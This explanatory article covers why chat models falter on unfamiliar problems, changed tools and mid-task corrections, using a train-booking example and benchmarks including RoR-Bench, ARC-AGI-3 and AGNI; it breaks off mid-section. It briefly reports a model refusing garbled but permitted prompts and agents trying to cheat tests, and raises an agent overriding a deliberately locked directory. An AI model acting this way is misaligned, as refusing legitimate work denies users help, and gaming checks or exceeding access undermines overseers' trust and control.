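# Why chat-based language models struggle with unexpected situations and with changing their minds mid-task

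## How a chat model produces a reply and continues a task

A chat model is a large language model trained to reply to a user in turns. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions, write documents and code, and, increasingly, complete whole tasks by operating other software. The models do much of this work well when the task resembles those in their training and nothing changes partway through. Researchers have found them less reliable when a problem departs from its usual form, a tool starts working differently, evidence contradicts something the model has already written, or the user changes the request midway.

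Suppose a user asks a chat model to book a train to Edinburgh on Friday morning for under £90, but doesn't say where she is starting from. The model lists two trains from London. She replies that she lives in Leeds, so the model searches again, finds a train and calls the booking tool, which returns an error that the model's instructions don't mention. The model's next step depends on which parts of the exchange it can still read and on which responses its training has made likely.

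### Tokens, weights and context

Software first splits the user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, says this list usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Until recently, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as tokens rather than individual letters.

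The model uses the numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The result is determined by its weights, which are numbers, learned in training, that set how strongly the units of the network act on one another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion weights for the larger model, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Software then picks one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again with the longer text. The reply about London trains is produced this way, so it is shorthand to say that the model "assumed" London. Nothing in the message pointed elsewhere, and London was a likely continuation of such a request, perhaps because so many British rail journeys in the training text begin there.

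The context is all the text the model can read when it writes the next token, including its own earlier replies. Its maximum size, called the context window, covers input and output combined. DeepSeek-V4 has a context window of one million tokens, while Olmo 3, a smaller family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of about 65,000.

The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. When the user writes that she lives in Leeds, this affects the model's replies only because it is now in the context. If she opens a new conversation the next day, the model may well offer London again, unless the product has saved a note of where she lives and adds it to the new context.

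### Three stages of training

Developers set the weights in stages, and the first is by far the largest. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the quantity that training pushes upwards as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

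$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token that actually comes next and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about −0.7 to the sum; at one in a hundred, it adds about −4.6. Training adjusts the weights so that the model less often gives the true next token a low probability. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The training text also stops at a certain date. According to Barolo, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with data that ended in September 2024. If a booking site changed its forms after that date, pretraining gave the model no information about the change.

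Pretraining yields a model that continues text rather than one that answers requests. Given the message about Edinburgh, it might produce three more messages from other travellers, as on a forum page. So developers next train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, describes the usual procedure. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chat model to write replies that the second model scores highly. The method suits qualities such as tone and politeness, for which no single correct reply exists. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes a stage of this kind because no automatic check can grade open-ended quality. Raters might prefer a reply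 that goes ahead with London trains, or one that first asks where the user lives, and training adjusts the model's weights toward whichever they prefer.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides the work between a generator, which writes many attempts, and a trainer, which changes the model's weights based on how those attempts scored. For the train errand, developers could build an imitation booking site and check whether the ticket has the right stations, date and price. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the method can reinforce only the kinds of attempts that the model already makes. If no attempt on the imitation site gets past a strange error, the training cannot reinforce recovering from it.

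Real training runs are messier than the three-stage outline. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every step of their training process in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then used example replies, preference pairs and checkable tasks, in that order. For the 32-billion-weight version, base training took about 47 days and everything afterwards about nine. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek had a model grade the attempt against written criteria. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. Anyone who blames a failure on preference training therefore has to establish first that the model went through it.

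### What the model carries from one turn to the next

A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the model. The model retains nothing about the task between turns, so the program around it keeps the record and sends it back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. With each new message, Codex sends the model the whole history again, including earlier replies, tool requests and the tools' results. Codex keeps the old text unchanged at the start of the new text to save computation, because the server can reuse its earlier work only if every token in that part is the same.

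Outdated or mistaken text stays in the context until a program or a person removes it. When the user of Codex moves to another folder, the program appends a message that gives the new folder and leaves the old message where it was. A chat about trains grows in the same way. When the model searches a second time, its context still contains the offer to look at trains from London and the two London trains, along with the later sentence about Leeds. The model will search from the right city only if the sentence about Leeds outweighs the earlier text in the computation of the next tokens.

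*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long chains of very simple steps and found that a model's own past errors in the context led to further errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved the results markedly. This works when each step needs only the latest result, but it would fail for the train booking, because the price limit and the destination are in the first message. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes in its review of the same experiments that past errors no longer had this effect when the models reasoned in writing before each answer.

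Programs do sometimes remove text. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the program replaces the history with a shorter version, a step that Bolin calls compaction. At first, the shorter version was a summary written by the model. It now also includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can use, so plain text is the main carrier of the task, though not the only one. In the errand, a summary that says "Travelling from Leeds, under £90" removes the London guess for good. If the summary kept the London trains but lost the correction, the model could not discover the mistake without asking again.

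### Reasoning runs

Before they answer, many current models write text addressed to no one, in which they break up the problem and try out possibilities. The literature mostly calls this text a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and went on to defend that answer for each line of the riddle. A model with one compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on a coffee bean. Writing the chain of thought let it drop a bad candidate before committing to an answer. The same report adds that chains of thought can also be irrelevant or repetitive.

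In the train errand, it would help for the model to write that the user gave no departure city and that London is only a guess. Developers can encourage this with instructions. For example, the highest of DeepSeek-V4's three effort settings adds an instruction to write down rejected hypotheses and leave no assumption unchecked.

Whether such a note stays in the context is a separate design choice. In ordinary conversation, DeepSeek-V4 discards its earlier reasoning as soon as the user sends a new message, but when it is working with tools, it keeps all of its reasoning to the end. If the user corrected the reply about London trains in a plain chat, the model would still have that reply in its context but not the remark that London was a guess. With tools, it would have both.

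### Agents

An agent is a chat model that acts through tools in repeated steps and reads the results. In the cycle Bolin describes, the model outputs either a message for the user or a request to a tool. If it outputs a request, the surrounding program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

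The agent in the errand can observe the railway only through the text its tools return. It requests trains from Leeds and receives a list. It then requests a ticket and receives an error such as "Error 417: invalid station". It can send the same request again, try another spelling, look for documentation, or tell the user that the booking failed. Repeating the request is sensible after a brief network fault but useless if the site has changed its rules, and the error message often doesn't show which has happened. Mistakes are also more serious here than in conversation, because buying a ticket from London by mistake wastes the user's money, while a wrong sentence about London trains wastes only a minute of her time.

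### Four different demands

The errand makes it possible to keep apart four things that people tend to lump together as "coping with surprises".

The error from the booking tool is a case of changed surroundings. Suppose that the tool accepted station names last month and now accepts only codes. The user wants the same journey and the same trains run; the agent has to find another way of doing what it was already doing. The correction about Leeds is contrary evidence. The user meant to leave from Leeds all along, so her request is what it always was, and the model had a fact wrong. Putting that right takes more than replacing one city name, because the two trains and their prices all followed from London and have to go too. (Whether the model's position has then changed, in the sense of what it is disposed to say however one asks, or only its latest reply, is a further matter.)

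If she had written "make it Saturday instead", she would have changed the request, but the model's earlier statements about Friday would not have been false. The model would need to replace the day and keep Leeds, Edinburgh and the £90. Finally, a problem can be unfamiliar even if nothing changes during the task. Suppose her employer refunds only tickets for trains that leave at a prime number of minutes past the hour. Timetables and prime numbers are each familiar to a model, but very little text combines them.

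These distinctions are not always clear in real cases. For example, the error "no such service on this date" is evidence that the timetable the model relied on is wrong, while the tool may be working correctly.

There is evidence of difficulty with all four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" and lists unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems among their weak points. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that old information disrupts the retrieval of newer updates far more in models than in people, that models often stick to learned patterns after the context has shifted, and that early inputs influence them too much. But much of that evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, and some newer results point the other way. In *GPT-6 Astra*,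 the September 2026 announcement of its current flagship, OpenAI claims a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. If that score is even roughly right, it is hard to defend a flat claim that chat models cannot adapt. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models with unchanged weights did better when they saw fewer of their past turns, so a failure may come from the program that manages the context as much as from the weights.

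We therefore need to explain when models fail to adapt, how often, and why. A single failed booking can't tell us this, because the model might have failed the easy version too. It is more informative to compare how the same model does when it gets "Leeds to Edinburgh, Friday, under £90" in a single message and when it has to reach the same ticket after a wrong guess, a correction and an error.

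## Unfamiliar problems and familiar problems with a changed detail

To find out whether the employer's rule about prime minutes causes a model to make mistakes, one would compare its bookings with and without the rule. Researchers similarly compare a model's answers on pairs of problems that differ in familiarity and in as little else as possible. The weakness of this method is that researchers have to know which problems are familiar to the model.

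### What out-of-distribution means

A problem is out-of-distribution if it differs from the model's training data in a way that matters for the task. The difference has to matter because every new request differs from the training data somehow. Perhaps nobody has ever typed this exact combination of date, station and price, but booking that train works the same way as booking any other. The rule about prime minutes does matter, because it changes what the model has to work out.

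Statisticians would apply the term to an example that is very improbable under the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody can write that distribution down for a chat model. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, which most developers keep secret, and the later stages add practice tasks that may not appear on any web page. Open data, as with Olmo 3, would solve only part of the problem. A researcher could search the data for the prime-minute rule, find nothing, and still have to decide whether a thousand puzzles about prime house numbers make the rule familiar.

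In the ARC Prize Foundation's tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think these grids as plain integers, without naming the test or mentioning colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the code these puzzles use. The foundation concludes that its puzzles are well represented in what the model learned. It also suspects that some models had been trained on so many similar puzzles, possibly machine-made ones, that they hardly needed to adapt to the new puzzles in the private test.

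Release dates can also suggest that a model was trained on test questions. In May 2024 a research group published a very short puzzle about a girl named Alice and her siblings. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, answered it almost perfectly. It did equally well when Bob replaced Alice, but much worse on a closely related version with both Alice and Bob, which the group had not yet released. The group then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle and got the same pattern. Leaked test questions could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that they do, and a month is little time for a puzzle to enter a model's training data.

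Because the training data is unknown, it is safer to describe exactly what a researcher changed than to just call a problem out-of-distribution. A failure can mean different things depending on whether the researcher reworded the same problem, changed one condition so that the usual answer became wrong, or gave the model a problem whose rules it had to discover by trial and error.

### The same problem in new words

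In the Alice puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions that differ only in the two numbers, none larger than seven, and tested each model at least 30 times on every combination of version and instruction style. On average, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored well below 40%, and several never answered correctly.

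The averages hide how much GPT-4's results varied across the four versions. It was almost always right on one and almost always wrong on another, although only the numbers had changed. To check whether the models lacked a simple skill, the researchers kept the first sentence but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models that had done badly on the original puzzle did well on all three questions, so they could read the numbers, handle the family relations and add one, but they failed to combine these skills reliably.

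Reasoning models did better, but not reliably. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%. A smaller model from the same family, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, averaged 0.3%, although it scored 73% on problems from AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong school students. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied little between versions. The researchers say nobody can rule out that these two had seen similar puzzles, and they concede that their puzzles are not very diverse. The paper appeared in January 2026, but it tested models from 2023 to early 2025, so its results describe older models.

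In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested more recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.5. They used one model from each of eight developers, with and without reasoning, and asked each question four times. For one comparison, they retold well-known probability paradoxes with a different story but the same mathematics. The models were close to perfect on nearly all the famous versions, but their scores fell by over 20% on average on the retold ones. The largest drops were mostly in models running without reasoning. Some of the stronger models explicitly identified the original paradox, so the retold version wasn't fully unfamiliar to them. The 20% figure is rough because the comparison drew on a set of only 20 counterintuitive problems.

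The strongest models mostly keep their accuracy even when the wording is changed much more harshly. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) garbled the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word, weaving two problems together word by word, or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The mathematics and the answers stayed the same, and the prompt explained how to decode the problem where necessary. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the garbled prompts. Golikov and colleagues guess that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts at manipulation. Such a refusal is a failure to cope with an unfamiliar input, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problem.

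The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did far worse. Qwen3-30B lost 47% on average, and the smallest model, Nemotron-7B, lost 53% or 54% (the paper gives both figures). Some of this has little to do with mathematics. Two of the open models fell to 0% when the researchers interleaved two problems letter by letter, which breaks words into fragments that the models rarely process as tokens. The direction of the text also mattered. When it ran along the rows of a grid, left to right and back again, Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3 scored 16%. When the same text ran along the columns, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3 to about 1%.

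Golikov and colleagues describe this as a gap between frontier and open-weight models, but it may be largely a gap in size. Their open models have between 7 and 120 billion weights, and they did not test the largest open ones, such as DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion. They also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. On one kind of garbling, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and got no answers right. A higher limit might have improved its score a little, though a model that writes that much without success is probably no longer making progress.

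The same researchers ran a second experiment without garbling. They put several unrelated AIME problems in a single prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last one. All five open-weight models did worse on a problem when they had solved others before it. The proprietary models held up better, although the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four, because of the cost. In the three open models whose internals the researchers could trace, the middle and late layers still gave between 10% and 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and their solutions. Attention sets how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. The researchers attribute the decline to this, which fits the results, but they didn't remove that attention to see whether accuracy recovered. In a chat, a small model may fail on a problem at the end of a long conversation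 that it could solve in a new one, even when nothing in the conversation is wrong.

### A familiar problem in which one condition has changed

A model that recognises a famous problem and recalls its answer can still be right when only the wording has changed, but it will be wrong if the change alters the answer. The Monty Hall problem is a good example because almost every text about it concludes that the player should switch doors.

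In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car stands behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. The first pick has a 1/3 chance of being right, and the host never reveals the car, so the remaining door has a 2/3 chance and the contestant should switch.

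Avena and colleagues changed what the contestant wants. Behind the doors are a car and two sheep, and one of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to have it back. The contestant can recognise this golden sheep, but the host doesn't know that it is special. The host opens, at random, one of the other doors that hides a sheep. It is the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch? The answer depends on how likely each first pick makes what has just happened:

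| Behind the first door | Probability of picking it | Probability that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If the contestant has picked the golden sheep, the ordinary one is the only sheep left for the host to show. If she has picked the car, the host could have shown either sheep. Given that the ordinary sheep has appeared, the probability that the golden sheep is behind her own door is

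$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6 + 0} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Staying wins two times in three and switching wins one time in three, the reverse of the classic result. Switching is better in the classic problem because the host never opens the door with the prize. Here the host avoids the car, which the contestant doesn't want, and he could well have opened the door with the prize. Since he didn't, there is evidence that she already has it.

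Several of the models answered "switch". Avena and colleagues don't say how many, so the case shows that current models can make this mistake but not how often. Their wider results suggest that it isn't an isolated failure. The models averaged 59% on the 20 counterintuitive problems, and the best of them, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning runs, reached 84%. The average on 50 ordinary textbook exercises was 96%. The two sets differ in more than whether a wrong answer seems intuitive, though, so familiar answers may not explain the whole gap.

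People do something similar. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people used three jars to measure out an amount of water. One method solved all the first problems. People could fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, this leaves 100. After some practice, most people used the same method to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, although they could simply have subtracted 3 from 23. Many then got stuck when they had to get 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the practised method gives the wrong amount and only subtracting 3 from 28 works. This last problem is the closest to the golden sheep. However, Luchins's participants had learned the method minutes earlier, whereas a model's habits come from training, which makes it harder to find out what they are.

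*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a test built out of such changes. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly brain teasers and reasoning exercises for children, and altered each one so that it looked almost the same but needed a different approach. They could not change only a number. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. The answer is after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the question is the same but the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

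On the 158 pairs of text puzzles, the average score fell by 52 points from the original to the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 86% to 23%, OpenAI's o1 from 86% to 30% and GPT-4.5 from 81% to 27%. GPT-4o marked the answers, and each figure is the average of five attempts. Scores still dropped a lot when Yan and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of the five attempts was right, so often none of the attempts contained the right approach. Training that narrows a model's strategies may be one reason. Reasoning runs helped on the original puzzles but did little for the altered ones, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27% without them and 25% with them.

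Silent correction of typing errors explains part of the failures, probably a small part. Users do make such errors, and a question about when two cars meet makes more sense if they drive towards each other. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the puzzles were correct as written and that they should follow the literal text. o1's score rose from 30% to 41%, but the average gap between scores on the original and altered puzzles only shrank from 52 to 47 points. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 82% to 44%. The models generally became too literal, for example refusing to call a game fair until someone had defined fairness.

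Among the altered texts, the 32 puzzles without a solution were the hardest. None of the nine leading models for which Yan and colleagues list results pointed out the impossibility more than 14% of the time. With the instruction about literal reading and one worked example of an unsolvable puzzle, GPT-4.5 reached 58%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5's improvement suggests that it could notice the problem but didn't unless something in the context prompted it to.

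The pairs of pictures suggest how the failure happens. Many showed famous optical illusions, with a question for which the usual explanation gives the wrong answer. GPT-4.5 had the highest score on the original pictures (91%) but one of the two lowest on the altered ones (18%). Yan and colleagues read the replies and found that OpenAI's models tended to name the illusion first, while Claude models usually didn't. Once a reply contains the name of a famous illusion, the textbook explanation is likely to follow, whatever the question was.

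All the models in RoR-Bench date from early 2025 or before, so its percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. An older test on videos with surprising events, where GPT-4o scored 65% and people scored 90%, has the same limitation. The golden sheep question is better evidence about recent models, because several 2026 models still got it wrong.

### Rules that the model has to discover

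ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player almost none of the information needed to win, whereas the prompts of the earlier puzzles contain everything needed for the answer. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. No text explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or hearts, and tried to make the games different from existing video games and from one another. As a practical check, they counted two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions together.

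The scoring matters for what follows. *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for playing these games, sets it out for a game with $L$ levels of which the player completes the first $k$:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\sum_{l \le k} w_l,\ \sum_{l \le k} w_l e_l\right), \qquad w_l = \frac{2l}{L(L+1)}, \qquad e_l = \min\left(1.15,\ (h_l/a_l)^2\right)$$

Here $w_l$ is the weight of level $l$. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for later levels. The factor $e_l$ measures efficiency by comparing $h_l$, the number of actions that people needed when they first met the level, with $a_l$, the number that the model needed. The ratio is squared. Suppose a model completes the first three of six levels and takes twice as many actions as people did. The completed levels carry 6/21 of the weight, or 29%, but the efficiency factor of one quarter reduces the score to 7%. A model can thus work out how to complete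 some levels and still get a very low score because it took too many actions. People can reportedly solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public ones.

Frontier models scored 0.26% when the test came out in March 2026, according to its launch announcement (ARC Prize, 2026). The best score in the revised paper a month later was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves.

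The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. In Astra's case, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games, a set it keeps for its own evaluations, with different amounts of reasoning:

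| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It is odd that keeping the reasoning helps so much at a setting that is supposed to produce none, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it. Perhaps most of the gain at that setting comes from the compacted history.

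An earlier result suggests the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) looks at GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, which had scored 7.8% in the official test. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters it dropped the oldest moves too. The model had to work out the game repeatedly from a list of past moves and a few short notes. When its reasoning was kept and its history compacted, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, and ARC Prize replied, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it uses one standard setup to keep the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable. The Standard harness shows which model copes best under equal conditions, but it makes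 little sense to erase a model's reasoning after each move when testing whether it can learn an unfamiliar game at all.

Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two numbers come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own first report had made the same mistake. Within the Standard harness the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large, and GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, had managed only 0.4% in the official test. A change of harness can't explain that. (Anthropic and Google have brought out newer models since, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports, so 62.7% may no longer be the record.)

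Astra also succeeded without trying every option. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. The action count measures how much experience Astra needed, but not how much computation, because it leaves out reasoning between moves. Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules found so far and the next moves, in a dense shorthand it invented. In a separate setup where it could run code, it played a maze game by first writing a program to find paths, then adding rules for combat and for guards that move. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw. This is close to how an agent should work when its first idea of a situation turns out to be incomplete.

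The rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that chat models can only repeat solutions from their training data. The semi-private games are not public, nobody tells the model the rules, and a memorised solution to one game should be of little use in another. But the games may still resemble Astra's training data. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, and a developer could produce thousands of similar ones for practice, as the foundation suspects happened with its earlier tests. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that private test material measures true generalisation only if it is out-of-distribution from anything public. Without Astra's training data, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned to discover rules in general or only the kind that occur in small grid games. Given the variety of the games, it probably has some general ability, but a test in this format can't settle the question.

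ARC Prize calls the result real progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. It notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Unlike the golden sheep, a game without words or known symbols has no famous answer for the model to unlearn, so Astra's 99.9% doesn't show whether it would stay or switch. The rules a player finds in a game also hold until the last level, whereas a booking tool that accepted station names yesterday may reject them today.

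## Tools and surroundings that stop working as the model assumed

An agent can work around a changed tool only if it discovers that something it relied on is no longer true. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied this ability in agents that work through a terminal, a text window for typing commands and reading the computer's output.

### Five steps from a changed environment to a new plan

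Suppose an agent has to save a report in the directory /workspace. It plans to write there because agents usually can, but someone has made the directory read-only. To cope, the agent has to complete five steps.

The agent meets the change when it runs a command that tries to write to /workspace. It observes the change if the terminal prints an error such as "Read-only file system". An agent that had switched off error messages would meet the change without observing it. The agent recognises the change if it treats the message as unexpected instead of carrying on as if the report existed. To diagnose the change, it must work out that the directory isn't writable. Writing "the save failed" only restates the symptom, and blaming its own program would lead it to fix the wrong thing. The agent then revises its plan, for instance by restoring write access and saving the report again. Singh and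 colleagues count a revision only if it gets past the obstacle and still serves the task, so saving the report in another folder would not count if the user needs it in /workspace.

The study suggests restoring write access, but that isn't always the right solution. An administrator may have locked the directory on purpose, in which case the agent should ask first. The study measures whether agents finish the task, and leaves testing whether they respect access limits to future work.

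### How AGNI makes one assumption false

Most random changes to a computer either make no difference to a given task or make it impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a program that starts from successful attempts. GPT-5.5 tries each original task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. A model then reads the attempts and lists things they relied on that the instructions didn't guarantee, such as a writable folder, a certain version of a program or the encoding of a text file. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. For the most promising proposals, it builds an altered environment and writes a new reference solution.

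AGNI keeps an altered task only if the new reference solution passes the test, the original one fails, and GPT-5.5 passes at least once in eight fresh attempts without being told about the change. A model also reads these attempts step by step, and AGNI discards the task if in any of them GPT-5.5 passed without adapting or tried to cheat the test.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background and then train a small statistical model. Agents normally start the server with nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI put a script with the same name in front of the real command, and the script does not start the server. Starting the server without nohup still works. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server directly and passed all three tests. In another, the same model kept using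 nohup and failed all three.

The researchers compare the share of single attempts that succeed (pass@1) on the original task, on the altered task, and on the altered task when the instructions announce the change. From these they compute the adaptation gap and the recovery fraction:

$$\Delta = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{altered}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{P_{\text{announced}} - P_{\text{altered}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{altered}}}$$

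In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts on the original tasks, 60% on the altered ones, and 81% on the altered ones when the instructions announce the change. The adaptation gap is 30 points. Announcing the change recovers 21 of those points, so the recovery fraction is 21/30, or 70%.

Singh and colleagues ran seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three existing collections, with five attempts per task. The table shows success rates in per cent, first on the original tasks and then on the altered ones.

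| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
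| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in every collection. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 dropped 22.5 points, from 97.0 to 74.5. A high score on the original tasks was a poor guide to how well a model would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but lost to it by twelve on the altered ones.

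These gaps don't measure how often a software update would break an agent in ordinary use. AGNI keeps only changes that defeat the original reference solution, so some fall in success is built into the test, and the researchers also chose the final tasks to cover a range of difficulty. The selection probably favors GPT-5.5, because AGNI discards any altered task that GPT-5.5 fails eight times in a row. Still, the changes matter for other models' ways of working too, since all seven models used the altered part of the environment in at least 90% of attempts and rarely succeeded without it. The changes are also fairly realistic, with 72% rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, though those ratings came from GPT-5.5.

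### Where the attempts break down

Announcing the change on Endless Terminals recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models, so most of the lost successes were within the models' abilities. The announcement saves the agent from having to find the cause, and it comes before the agent has made a plan, so the agent never has to give one up. The rest of the gap comes from tasks that were harder for the models even when they knew what had changed.

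The researchers had GPT-5.5 read the attempts on Endless Terminals and mark which of the five steps each one reached, to see where agents failed after an unannounced change. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and successfully revised its plan in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok.

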